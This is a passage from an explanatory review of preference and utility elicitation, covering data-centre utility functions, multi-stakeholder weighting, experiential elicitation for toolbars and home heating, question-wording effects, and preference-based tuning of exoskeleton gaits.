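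The arbiter's own calculations were the bottleneck. Computing time grew roughly as the number of applications raised to the power of the number of questions per application. With more than four applications, asking each more than 15 questions took too long, even with a shortcut that cut computing time by a factor of nearly 100. *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing* (Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues, 2005) introduced a significantly faster algorithm. It also introduced new rules for choosing questions, which found near-optimal allocations from very little utility information.

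They also compared these rules with Nelder-Mead search, measuring how much utility information each required. Nelder-Mead evaluates a handful of points, replaces the worst with a more promising one nearby, and repeats. It needs very little computing between evaluations, so it is an obvious alternative when calculating regret takes a lot of computing. However, it gives no upper bound on the remaining loss, so the arbiter has no basis for deciding whether another question is worth asking. It can also get stuck where utility is flat, as it is for any response time well above an application's threshold, because no nearby point is better.

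Programs gave all the answers in these experiments. A manager program can return an exact number, whereas a carer might be able to give only a yes or no. Its answers are also truthful, because the applications are all meant to maximise the organisation's total utility. If the applications belonged to rival companies, each could get more servers by exaggerating.

The human preference is expressed in the service-level function, which a manager uses to calculate its answers. Zero regret means that the arbiter has found the best allocation under that function. If the function wrongly rates a slow website no higher than one that is down, more queries to the manager will not reveal the mistake.

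### Writing the service-level function

Kephart names service agreements, preference elicitation and simple templates as the three sources for these functions. An agreement that specifies payments and penalties for each response time comes closest to a ready-made utility function. But it covers only what the parties include, and Walsh and colleagues would let the data centre add considerations such as its reputation for good service. They also expect people to have difficulty expressing their utility for the parts of a large system.

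Kephart gives the example of data centre cooling, which can use about half of a centre's energy because operators overcool. An administrator wants to save energy while keeping the whole room below a maximum temperature. The natural template multiplies the money saved by a temperature score, which is 1 if every sensor is below the limit and 0 otherwise. But this gives a room with one sensor above the limit the same score as a room with ten, and most administrators would much prefer the first.

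Kephart's remedy is to replace each sensor's sudden drop from 1 to 0 with a gradual one,

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(T_max − T))),

where T is the sensor's temperature, T_max is the limit and α sets how steep the drop is. The room's score is the product of the sensors' scores. With α = 2, a sensor one degree too hot scores 0.12. If the other nine are well below the limit, the room also scores about 0.12, but if all ten are one degree too hot it scores less than a billionth.

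This fixes the ranking, but the score now depends on the number of sensors. Ten sensors that are each one degree below the limit have a combined score of 0.28. If the administrator installs ten more in the same room, at the same temperature, the score drops to 0.08, and the system has more reason to cool the room even though it is no hotter. Using only the hottest sensor's temperature would avoid this, but would again ignore how many sensors are too hot. Kephart's group tried several forms, some multiplied and some added, and calls the elicitation "not trivial".

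These choices affect what the machines do. The group measured energy use and temperature at different fan speeds. For a limit below 76°F, the best plan was to run both air conditioners' fans at 60 per cent, and for a limit above 84°F, it was to switch one off. The estimated energy savings were 10 to 12 per cent.

The choice of utility function also significantly affected the results of another IBM experiment that Kephart reports, in which software moved work onto fewer servers and switched off the rest. The researchers tried three functions: one that always met the service agreement, one that always maximised performance, and one that accepted 10 per cent less performance for a 10 per cent saving in power. They could save up to 65 per cent of the power without violating the agreement. *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, by Das, Kephart and colleagues,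 also demonstrates a prototype for saving power without sacrificing performance objectives. Researchers can use such prototypes to measure how much power a given function saves, but somebody still has to decide how much delay to accept for each kilowatt-hour saved.

### Stakeholders who disagree

Several people usually have a say in that decision. In *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, Wohlrab and Garlan (2021) proposed a method for combining their preferences into one weighted sum. In *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions for multi-stakeholder self-adaptive systems*, Wohlrab and Garlan (2022) extended the method with software that finds conflicts and suggests ways to resolve them. Their example is a mobile robot whose speed, safety and energy use matter to different people.

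Each person compares the attributes in pairs by moving sliders. The software converts each answer to a number on a scale of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, where 1 means "equally preferred" and 9 means "extremely preferred". For example, someone might very strongly prefer safety to speed (7), extremely prefer safety to energy (9), and be indifferent between speed and energy (1). These answers are slightly inconsistent, because someone indifferent between speed and energy should prefer safety to each of them equally. The software finds the weights that best fit the answers, here about 0.8 for safety and 0.1 for each of the others. If the answers are too inconsistent, it prompts the person to revise them.

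The method, not the respondent, assigns numbers to the words. With only two attributes, a moderate preference produces weights of 0.75 and 0.25, whether or not the person would give up some of the less important attribute to gain a third as much of the more important one. The comparison also leaves out the range of outcomes, as does a question about how important a car's power is. Asking about specific amounts, as in the trade-offs between delay and prompts for COACH, would avoid both problems but take more work.

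To check for agreement, the software compares how the stakeholders rank the attributes. It calculates Kendall's coefficient,

W = 12S/(k²(n³ − n)),

where k people rank n attributes, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each attribute's total rank and the average total. If three people rank three attributes identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If each attribute comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0. The software accepts a W of 0.3 or more. Because W uses only the order, it can miss large disagreements. Someone with weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 agrees perfectly, on this measure, with someone whose weights are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25.

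When W is too low, the software suggests changes that would raise it enough. For instance, it might suggest that an end user lower the slider for speed over safety, or persuade the safety expert to care less about safety. The stakeholders can then discuss these suggestions in a chat window. This may help them compromise, but it also invites people to change their stated preferences until W passes a threshold, so the result may depend more on who gave way than on what anyone wants.

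The final weights are an average of everyone's weights, in which people with more authority have more influence. If all the stakeholders accept the same scores for each attribute, the robot will choose the plan with the highest average utility across stakeholders. However, a stakeholder can pull the average closer to their true weight by exaggerating. Suppose two people have equal authority and their true weights for safety are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. The first can raise the average to 0.55 by claiming a weight of 0.9.

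Stakeholders can set hard limits, which cannot be averaged. The software detects when these limits conflict, for example when an end user sets a minimum robot speed of 2 metres per second and a safety expert sets a maximum of 1. One of them can then drop their limit, the person with more authority can decide, or they can negotiate.

Wohlrab and Garlan tested the software in a user study with 14 people from universities, mostly researchers and doctoral students, in sessions of about an hour. Each participant played an assigned stakeholder while a researcher played another in the chat. The participants found the mechanisms for detecting and resolving conflicts very useful, although 40 per cent said the software was not easy to use. The study provides evidence about whether people understand the process, but it cannot show how real stakeholders would negotiate, because the participants had no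 stake in the outcome. Wohlrab and Garlan expect that real stakeholders might fight harder for their positions. The study also did not test whether the agreed weights make a robot behave the way its users prefer.

People may also agree on weights without foreseeing the consequences. In *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*, Nilsson (2023) interviewed people about this and found that they struggled with the mathematics, the complexity and the lack of time. A robot that gives safety the most weight may still take a slightly less safe route because it is much faster. Nilsson built a tool that draws the best route for the chosen weights and explains in words how it compares with others. In a second user study, participants thought the tool eased these difficulties, especially the complexity. These results do not show whether people would set better weights with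 it.

### Changing the weights while the system runs

Administrators need to be able to change their minds, and the IBM prototype let them edit a utility function during operation. Researchers have also proposed software that revises the weights itself as conditions change. Such software could wrongly treat a change in circumstances as a change in preference. When demand doubles, the best allocation changes even though an extra millisecond of delay matters as much to the administrator as before. Software that raises the weight on speed whenever responses slow down would override the administrator's preferences.

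An attribute's weight depends on the range of its possible levels, so when that range changes, the weight must change to express the same preferences. Suppose response times have varied between 10 and 50 milliseconds, and a fault extends the range to 90. If the software rescales the local score so that 90 milliseconds counts as 0, each millisecond counts for half as much as before. The weight on response time must then double relative to the other weights. Software can make this correction without consulting anyone.

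### A single setting or a sentence

Some cloud databases replace the utility function with a single setting between low cost and high performance. This is a template with one unknown, the price of delay. Suppose a nightly report takes 60 minutes and costs $4 on a small machine, 30 minutes and $5 on a medium one, or 20 minutes and $9 on a large one. If an hour's delay costs the user v dollars, the total costs in dollars are 4 + v, 5 + v/2 and 9 + v/3. The medium machine has the lowest total for any v between 2 and 24, so a user who is unsure whether an hour's delay costs $5 or $20 doesn't have to decide.

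A slider marked only "cost" at one end and "performance" at the other doesn't show the user which position corresponds to $5 an hour, or that a wide range of positions would make no difference. Showing the three times and prices would let the user choose directly, provided the predictions are accurate. If the report actually takes 50 minutes on the medium machine, the user will have based a sensible choice on a wrong prediction.

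Operators can also describe what they want in ordinary language and have a language model write the utility function. They then don't have to do the mathematics, but the function may still depend on preferences they haven't stated. For example, an instruction to keep every sensor below 80°F and save as much energy as possible translates most directly into Kephart's original template, which gives the same utility whether one sensor is too hot or ten are. Any function that penalizes overheating gradually needs a number for how much overheating is acceptable for a given energy saving, and the instruction doesn't include one. If the language model fills in a plausible number, the operator may not notice that it was a guess.

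Comparing the generated function with one that an expert wrote for the same sentence would catch translation errors, such as a limit in the wrong unit, but it would not show whether the expert weighed the goals as the operator would. A better check would be to generate several functions that all fit the sentence and look for outcomes that they rank differently. The system could then ask the operator to choose between two such outcomes, such as a room with one sensor reading 81°F and a room where no sensor reads too hot but the electricity bill is higher.

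## Letting users try the options before they answer

In experiential elicitation, people use the options before saying which they prefer, or answer questions mainly about conditions they have recently experienced. Someone choosing settings for a new kind of help lacks the experience of an operator who has run a server room for years and knows what an overheated sensor means. For example, a person who has never used word completion may expect to hate the suggestions and then come to rely on them, or the reverse.

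### What people expect and what they feel

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate several meanings of "utility". Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels. Predicted utility is how good or bad a person expects it to feel. Decision utility, which gambles and comparisons measure, is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. In one of their examples, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock overnight, so every morning he is indifferent between the toasters. A program that learned a reward function from his choices would give the shock no weight.

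People with normal memories are also bad at predicting what they will like. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, people ate ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to music, repeatedly for a week, and could not predict whether they would come to like it more or less. People tend to underestimate how much they will get used to things, and they often judge a lasting state by imagining the moment it begins.

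Both habits make it hard for users to judge new assistance from a description. A spoken prompt is novel the first time, but by the hundredth it may be comforting or irritating. Users can't tell from a screenshot of a toolbar what it is like to search it fifty times a day.

### Two hours with a toolbar

Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, compared describing options to users with letting users try them. Their program helps people highlight words in PowerPoint by predicting which font style they want and showing a toolbar of icons, each of which applies a whole style at once. Because the prediction may be wrong, the program has to weigh the chance of a useful icon against the nuisance of reading the toolbar. This requires a measure of how strongly the user prefers one toolbar to another, not just a ranking.

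The researchers described each outcome by three features. The toolbar had 1, 5 or 10 icons. Its best icon saved 0, 2 or 4 of the four steps needed to make the style by hand. The task was easy or hard, and in the hard version all the colours were shades of red and the fonts looked alike. This gives 18 outcomes, from a single icon that saves all four steps in an easy task to ten icons that save none in a hard one.

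Every question was a bound query that compared a fixed outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. In the conceptual version, participants read a description, looked at screenshots and imagined using each system repeatedly. In the experiential version, they completed 20 highlighting tasks for each question, ten with the fixed outcome and ten with the gamble. If the gamble gave a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, seven of its ten tasks had the best toolbar and three had the worst, in random order. Participants then said which set of ten they preferred, so they did not have to interpret a stated probability.

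Hui and Boutilier also tried two shorter hybrids, called primed and primed+.

| Procedure | People | Average time | Experience before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 13 | 30 minutes | None |
| Primed | 9 | 30 minutes | A training session |
| Primed+ | 8 | 60 minutes | A training session and five experiential questions |
| Experiential | 8 | 2 hours, over two sessions | 20 tasks for every question |

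In this user study, the mean utilities of the experiential and conceptual groups differed significantly when the researchers tested all outcomes together (p < 0.01). People who had done the tasks gave most outcomes a higher utility, including toolbars that helped only partly. Hui and Boutilier think people who only imagine the work underestimate how much help is worth over many repetitions. One exception was a ten-icon toolbar that contained a perfect icon in the hard task. People liked it less after using it, possibly because they had not expected such trouble finding the right icon among near-identical ones.

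The training session alone moved answers the other way, with the primed group generally giving lower utilities than people who had only read descriptions. Adding five experiential questions brought the answers close to those of the experiential group. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the session was long enough to show the effort of searching a toolbar but too short to show the benefit of having one. If they are right, a five-minute demonstration of an assistive device could put people off help they would value after a week.

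The evidence is thin, however. The main comparison estimates how 18 utilities vary together from only 21 people. When the researchers tested the outcomes one at a time, only the one with a single useless icon in an easy task differed significantly. With that many tests at the 5 per cent level, chance would produce about one such result. Neither hybrid differed significantly from the conceptual group on any single outcome.

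The study also had no independent measure of what participants preferred. It gives some evidence that experience changes answers, but it cannot show that experience makes them more accurate, as Hui and Boutilier acknowledge. A stronger test would give people toolbars built from each kind of answer and record which ones they switched off after a month.

The procedure also has practical drawbacks. Participants in the experiential group tired early and needed breaks to keep the options distinct. Those in the conceptual group did not seem tired, but they needed long explanations and sometimes contradicted their earlier answers.

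### Answers from memory

Someone who answers after ten tasks is reporting remembered utility, which has its own errors. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's memory of an episode depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end. In a Toronto hospital, patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The average of their peak and final discomfort correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure. The procedure's length correlated with that rating at only 0.03, although lengths varied widely around an average of 23 minutes.

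A second study, with 682 patients, tested whether a milder ending would improve how patients remembered the procedure, as this pattern predicts. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, which was uncomfortable but, for many patients, milder than what came before. The patients given the extra minute remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, even though they had gone through more discomfort in total.

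A reward function adds up moments, so people who remember an experience by the average of its peak and its end could give misleading answers about mixtures of good and bad help. Suppose a useless toolbar causes 6 units of annoyance and a perfect one causes none. Ten tasks cause 12 units in total if two of the toolbars are useless, and 30 if five are. But for either mixture, the average of peak and end is 6 if the last toolbar is useless and 3 if it is perfect. Someone who judged only by this average would notice a difference between the mixtures only because the second is more likely to end with a useless toolbar.

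The studies behind this rule involved short films and medical procedures, so the rule may be weaker for toolbars. As a remedy, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking about the duration and the average intensity separately, which would suit either case. After ten tasks, the program could ask how many of the toolbars were annoying and how annoying a typical one was.

Their standard for judging an episode is the undiscounted sum of the reports from each moment, which matches the value of a policy when the discount factor is 1. *Back to Kahneman* points out that this requires the reports to capture everything relevant about each moment, and the episode to be independent of others. Handwashing would fail the second condition if a frustrating wash in the morning made someone refuse help in the evening.

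### Asking about conditions the user knows

A home system can't stage 20 tasks for every question, but people experience many of the relevant conditions anyway. *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019) describes a program that uses this experience to learn their preferences. The program controls a house's heating and cooling as electricity prices change, so it needs an estimate of how much discomfort a given saving would justify. Someone who is hot in July will struggle to say what an extra degree is worth in January.

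The program uses relative value queries, asking the user how much better one state is than another at the moment it occurs. For example, it might ask how much money the user would have to save to accept a house one degree warmer for the next hour. Giving an amount is harder than answering yes or no, but the user doesn't have to evaluate a gamble or predict later effects.

Such answers show only the differences between rewards, so the estimated rewards could all be off by the same constant. In a task that ends, adding a constant to every reward can lead to a bad policy, but it does no harm here because the heating decisions continue indefinitely.

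In the model, the answer to a question about states x and x′ is

y = r(x) − r(x′) + noise,

and the noise has the standard deviation

σ = a + b[d(x, x′) + min over z of (1 + δ)ᵏ(d(x, z) + d(x′, z))].

Here d measures how different two states are, and z can be the present state or any earlier state, from k hours ago. The factor (1 + δ)ᵏ makes old experiences less useful. In the simulations, a and b were both 0.05 and δ was 0.01.

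Suppose x and x′ are one unit apart. If the user is in x now, σ is 0.15. If the user was last in x a week ago and has been in very different conditions since, σ is about 0.37. If the user was last in x last summer, the memory of it does not reduce the noise under this formula, and the noise depends on how far the two states are from conditions the user has experienced more recently.

The cost of a question follows a similar formula, which adds an extra amount when the two states are so alike that the user can hardly tell them apart. Perrault and Boutilier based the formulas on general principles, including findings about the smallest differences people notice, and did not fit them to answers from householders.

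### Estimating a whole reward function from a few answers

The heating model has 3.5 million states, so the program has to generalise. Instead of an additive reward, Perrault and Boutilier use a Gaussian process, which here assumes only that similar states tend to have similar rewards. It treats the unknown rewards as jointly normal random variables, with a covariance that shrinks with distance:

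k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

The length scale ℓ determines how far an answer about one state informs the estimates for others. If every reward has a prior mean of 0, then after one answer y about x and x′ the estimated reward of any state z is

y[k(z, x) − k(z, x′)]/[2 − 2k(x, x′) + σ²].

Suppose temperature is the only feature, with ℓ = 2 degrees and σ² = 0.2. The user says an hour at 20°C is worth $1 more than an hour at 22°C.

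| Temperature | Estimated reward per hour |
|---|---|
| 19°C | $0.57 |
| 20°C | $0.40 |
| 22°C | −$0.40 |
| 24°C | −$0.48 |
| 30°C | $0.00 |

The estimated difference between 20 and 22 degrees is $0.80 rather than $1, because the program allows for noise in the answer. It also infers that 19 degrees is probably pleasant and 24 unpleasant, but has learned almost nothing about 30. With more answers, the program does the same calculation with matrices. It calculates how uncertain each estimate is and uses this to decide whether to ask another question.

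### When a question is worth its cost

The expected value of information is the average improvement in the best policy that an answer would make possible:

EVOI(q) = E[V*(after the answer to q)] − V*(now).

V* is the value of the best policy under the program's current beliefs, and the average is over the answers the user might give. If the program only has to maximize expected value, it can find this policy by treating each estimated reward as the true one.

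Suppose that turning the heating down saves $0.50 an hour, and the program assigns equal probability to the lost comfort being worth $0.20 or $1.00 an hour. The average is $0.60, so the program leaves the heating alone. If a question would reveal the true value, there is an even chance that the program could then turn the heating down and gain $0.30 an hour. The question is therefore worth $0.15 an hour. If the user's effort and the interruption are valued at $0.35, the question is worth asking for a three-hour evening but not for a two-hour one.

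This method lacks the guarantee that minimax regret offers, because the expected value depends on the program's probabilities being reasonable. But it gives the program a dollar figure to compare directly with the cost of bothering someone. To estimate that figure, Perrault and Boutilier draw ten possible answers, find the best policy after each and average the gains. The estimate ignores what later questions might add.

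### A thousand hours of heating

Tests of the program combined simulated users with real weather data from Austin, Texas. Each simulated user had a favourite indoor temperature between 18 and 22°C, which shifted with the temperature outside. Every hour, the program considered one question, which compared the state likely to follow its best action with the state likely to follow its second best. This kept the questions relevant and close to current conditions.

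| Strategy | Questions | Query cost | Total reward after query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the reward function from the start | 0 | $0 | $1,248 |
| Ask when the expected value exceeds the cost | 180 | $58 | $892 |
| Ask every hour for the first 200 hours | 200 | about $70 | $861 |
| Ask every hour | 1,000 | $348 | $664 |
| Never heat or cool | 0 | $0 | $514 |

Asking every hour led to slightly better control. Without the query costs, it would have earned about $1,012, compared with $950 for the selective program. The selective program earned more after query costs because it asked less than a fifth as many questions. It asked 44 of them in the first 100 hours.

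The selective program earned only $31 more than the program that asked 200 questions at the start. The lead grew when later rewards counted for less. With a discount of 1 per cent an hour, which halves the weight of a dollar after about three days, the selective program earned 64.6 and the early questioner 55.0. Only the selective program did better than never heating or cooling, which earned 57.3.

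These results depend on the assumed cost of a question, which averaged about a third of a dollar. If questions were almost free, asking every hour would be the best strategy. The program was also given the cost formula, whereas a real system would have to estimate how much each person minds being asked. The formula doesn't assign a higher cost to a question at three in the morning than to one at noon. The selective program asked about four questions a day over six weeks, and only trials with real households can show whether people would put up with that.

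The noise model also makes the favourable assumption that a fixed preference lies behind every noisy answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) compares this kind of noise with variation in the preferences themselves, again using simulated respondents. One method of choosing questions carefully did better than asking at random when only the answers were noisy, but mostly did no better when the preferences varied. If someone's idea of a comfortable room changes with their mood, well-chosen questions may help less than the heating simulation suggests.

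### Why asking and controlling go together

Regan and Boutilier could treat elicitation as a separate stage because a simulated carer's answers did not depend on what the device was doing. In the heating model, the program's actions determine what the user experiences, and that experience determines which questions the user can answer well.

Suppose nobody in a household knows whether they would mind a bedroom at 16°C until they have slept in one. Trying it costs $1 in expected discomfort. There is an even chance that they would not mind, and the program could then save $0.20 on each of the next 99 nights, so the trial saves $9.90 on average. A program that chose the best temperature under its current estimates before looking for a good question might never cool the bedroom, and so never be able to ask about it. Perrault and Boutilier proved that the loss from ignoring how actions affect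 which questions can be asked can be arbitrarily large.

In principle, a program could plan its actions and questions together by treating the unknown reward function as a hidden part of the state, much as COACH treats the stage of handwashing. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, even for simple problems, so the heating program takes whatever action looks best now and never makes a room colder just to learn something. This works well enough when changes in the weather give users varied experience, but it would fail in tasks where the program has to create the informative experience itself.

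A second simulation varied the weather, with 500 hours of winter, 500 of summer and then the same winter hours again. When summer came, the quality of every learning program's policy fell by about 17 per cent. The users' reward functions had not changed, but the programs had learned only the part that applied in winter. The selective program asked more questions in summer but not when winter returned, because it already had good estimates for winter conditions. Programs that had used up a fixed allowance of 250 questions during the first winter could ask none in summer and did badly.

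### How the question changes the answer

Displayed information can alter answers, as experience can. In the delivery game, showing each clip's summed reward, or its shortfall from the best possible driving, moved people's choices towards that measure. In two further user studies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to shift choices without displaying either figure while people chose. In one, with ten people per group, they trained participants to calculate a measure. In the other, with nine per group, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage choices based on summed reward, and the other asked which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage choices based on shortfall.

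The table shows how often people chose the clip that the measure favoured, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Summed reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training in the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

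All four changes towards summed reward were statistically significant, but only the first two changes towards shortfall were. People already leaned towards shortfall, which left less room for change. In the follow-up study with a second game, people trained to calculate shortfall also found it harder to concentrate.

The wording of a question can have unintended effects. In another follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. They asked some people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them judge where the van ended up. The wording had no significant effect of that kind, but it made people more likely to judge whether the van had made good decisions.

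The training results need care for two reasons. First, the researchers changed the question as well as training participants, so people trained on summed reward had to say which path had the highest "score so far", which asks for arithmetic rather than a preference. Second, many participants failed the checks on understanding and attention. The researchers replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the summed-reward group, but only 1 of 11 in the shortfall group, so the remaining participants may have differed between groups in more than their training. An assistive device also cannot replace users who misunderstand its questions.

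### Correction or distortion

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people turn their wants into answers without changing the wants themselves. This aim is reasonable because a program that treats choices as reflecting summed reward will misread the answers of a user who is judging by future prospects. A clear question therefore includes an explanation of how the program will interpret the choice.

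The researchers had taught people the game's true rewards, so they could check whether the influence helped. Displaying either figure generally made the learned reward functions produce near-optimal driving more often, as did rewording the question in the original game. Training people to use summed reward made the learned functions worse, even though people's choices fitted the assumed model much better. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what summed rewards can reveal. A closer fit to a model therefore doesn't by itself show that answers have improved.

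Participants' own opinions are another reason for caution. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained on shortfall averaged 6.3. People in the first group often followed a rule that they only half accepted. If a carer did the same when answering questions about prompts, the device would learn the rule taught in training instead of the carer's own view.

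Real users have not been taught a reward function, so the same influence is harder to judge. Suppose a heating app displays "saves $4 a month" beside one of two settings. The display experiment suggests that choices would shift towards the cheaper setting even if nobody told users to consider money. That shift would correct the choice of someone who had forgotten about the bill, but the figure might lead someone else to give too little weight to comfort, which has no number beside it. The risk is greatest when the figure comes from the designer's guess at the reward function, because the program would then partly learn that guess back from the user.

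Designers also cannot remove every influence on a user's answer. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it, drawing on whatever the question brings to mind. This would mean that even the plainest wording helps shape the answer.

Designers can choose between directing people's attention and telling them what to conclude. In a user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants compared ways a robot could carry a mug. In some conditions, they first read an explanation that named the feature the robot's reward left unclear, such as the distance from a laptop. An explanation like this gives people a reason to look at the laptop but leaves the comparison to them, which is safer than displaying a score for each path.

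Designers can check whether a question's wording influences the answer by asking it in two ways. If a user of a heating app prefers the cooler setting both when the app mentions the saving and when it describes the temperature, the wording is probably not deciding the answer. If the answers conflict, the app could run each setting for a few days and ask again. Pommeranz and colleagues found that people do not want to spend extra effort where it seems unnecessary, so such a trial makes sense only if the answer would change what the heating does.

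## Tuning exoskeletons, prostheses and hearing aids from comparisons

Someone with a hearing aid can compare two settings in seconds. Someone walking in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves or assists the joints, can do it in a minute or so, while a household may need days to compare two heating settings. Few exoskeleton wearers could say how much torque they want at the ankle or when in the stride it should peak. They may even notice that two timings differ without knowing which is earlier. But when they have just felt two settings, they can usually say which one they liked better.

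### Finding a comfortable step length

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced CoSpar, an algorithm that learns from such answers. They tested it on Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that enables people who cannot move their legs to walk. Engineers had computed a library of stable gaits in advance, so the algorithm only had to find the most comfortable one.

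In the first experiment the gaits differed only in step length, with 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. CoSpar repeats these steps:

1. It holds an estimate of the utility of every step length, with a measure of uncertainty. Like the heating program, it uses a Gaussian process, so similar lengths have similar estimates.
2. It draws at random one complete utility curve that is plausible under these estimates, and selects the step length at the curve's peak.
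3. The user walks for as long as they like, then says whether this was better or worse than the previous trial, or that they have no preference.
4. The user can also ask for a longer or shorter step. The algorithm records this as a preference for the suggested length over the one just tried.
5. It updates all the estimates and draws a new curve.

The update uses the noisy comparison model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one:

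P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B))/(√2 σ)),

where f is the utility, σ is the noise in each judgement and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a user tries 10 and 13 centimetres and prefers 13. With a length scale of 3 centimetres and σ = 0.28, on a scale where every estimate starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the new estimates are as follows.

| Step length | Estimated utility |
|---|---|
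| 8 cm | −0.45 |
| 10 cm | −0.32 |
| 13 cm | 0.32 |
| 15 cm | 0.45 |
| 18 cm | 0.18 |

The estimate for 15 centimetres is now higher than the one for 13, although the user has never tried 15. This is because the user preferred a longer step, and there is no evidence yet of what length is too long. The estimate for 18 centimetres has changed less because 18 is further from both lengths tried.

Because the algorithm draws its curve at random, the probability that it tries a given length equals the chance that this length is the best. It therefore still tries lengths it has little data on, but stops trying those that are almost certainly bad. Users had trouble remembering more than two trials, so they compared each gait only with the one before it.

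### Searching six features at once

A gait with six adjustable features, each at ten levels, has a million versions. CoSpar updates its estimate of every version after each answer from the user. With four features, each update took inconveniently long for a person standing in the exoskeleton, and with five, the calculation was infeasible.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this with LineCoSpar. In each round, it draws a line in a random direction through the gait currently estimated to be best. It considers only the points on that line and the gaits that the user has already tried or suggested. With ten points on each line, it considers at most 68 gaits in the thirtieth round. A line might run towards longer and slower steps, so a single trial can test both changes at once.

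Neither algorithm has a rule against gaits that frighten the user. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, added one. Users label each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", where "very bad" means that they felt unsafe or never want to repeat it. ROIAL keeps a gait as a candidate only if

estimated utility + λ × standard deviation > b,

where b is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad". The researchers set λ to 0.45. If b is −1, a gait with an estimate of −1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about −1.08, and the algorithm avoids it. With a standard deviation of 1 the same gait scores −0.85 and stays in. A negative λ would exclude both.

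With a positive value, users will experience some bad gaits, because the algorithm leans toward treating unfamiliar gaits as acceptable. Li and colleagues accept this for gaits that are merely unpleasant. A positive value would be the wrong choice if a bad setting could make someone fall.

ROIAL also differs from CoSpar and LineCoSpar in that it is designed to learn a user's preferences over all the acceptable gaits, while the other two run most of their trials near the user's favourites. ROIAL therefore picks trials where its model can't predict the user's answer but the user is likely to be sure of it.

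### Do users like the result?

Most users of these algorithms have been able-bodied volunteers, who do not need Atalante. In *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, Tucker (2023) also worked with two people with complete motor paraplegia, using ROIAL on one day and LineCoSpar on another. Wandercraft, which makes Atalante, gave technical support to all these user studies.

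| Method | Users | Features | Trials each | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 able-bodied | 1 | 20 | Blind rankings of three gaits matched the estimates for all three users |
| LineCoSpar | 6 able-bodied | 6 | 30 | Users preferred the final gait to a random one in 20 of 24 choices |
| ROIAL | 3 able-bodied | 4 | 30 | Most labels were within one category of the prediction |
| ROIAL, then LineCoSpar | 2 with paraplegia | 3 | 30 and 40 | Both users labelled the final gait "good" |

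The final gait was chosen in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the method failed for one of the six users. Four users chose the final gait every time and a fifth chose it three times out of four, but the sixth preferred the random gait in three of four comparisons. ROIAL's result is weaker than it sounds, because a program that always guessed "neutral" would also be within one category of "bad", "neutral" and "good".

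One of the two people with paraplegia had spent over 300 hours in Atalante and the other fewer than 30. They took a five-minute break every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores, and the sessions ended when the operator thought the gait was good enough. Their first, coarse preference maps were similar, but their final gaits differed, at 74 and 80 steps a minute. Each user judged the final gait only once and did not compare it with a clinician's choice, so the study shows that the procedure is practical for the intended users but gives little evidence of how good the resulting gaits are.

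The breaks also show a limit of the method. A person with little feeling in their legs may not notice that a gait is chafing or pressing on the skin, so their comparisons cannot teach the algorithm to avoid it. Someone else has to rule out such gaits beforehand.

Tucker also let the algorithms tune how Atalante turns on the spot, with one non-disabled user and 100 trials. An expert had spent about two months tuning the same behaviour by hand. The algorithms' settings were close to the expert's, except for one that had little effect, and the expert found the turns comparable. This is better evidence than beating random settings, though it comes from a single user.

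### Self-tuning and repeatability

With only two settings to tune, people can search for the combination they prefer without an algorithm. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, studied 24 non-disabled people, half of whom already knew the technology, as they walked in ankle exoskeletons. Participants adjusted the settings on a touchscreen showing a blank grid. One axis changed the peak torque and the other changed its timing, but nobody told them this. They settled on a favourite in 105 seconds on average.

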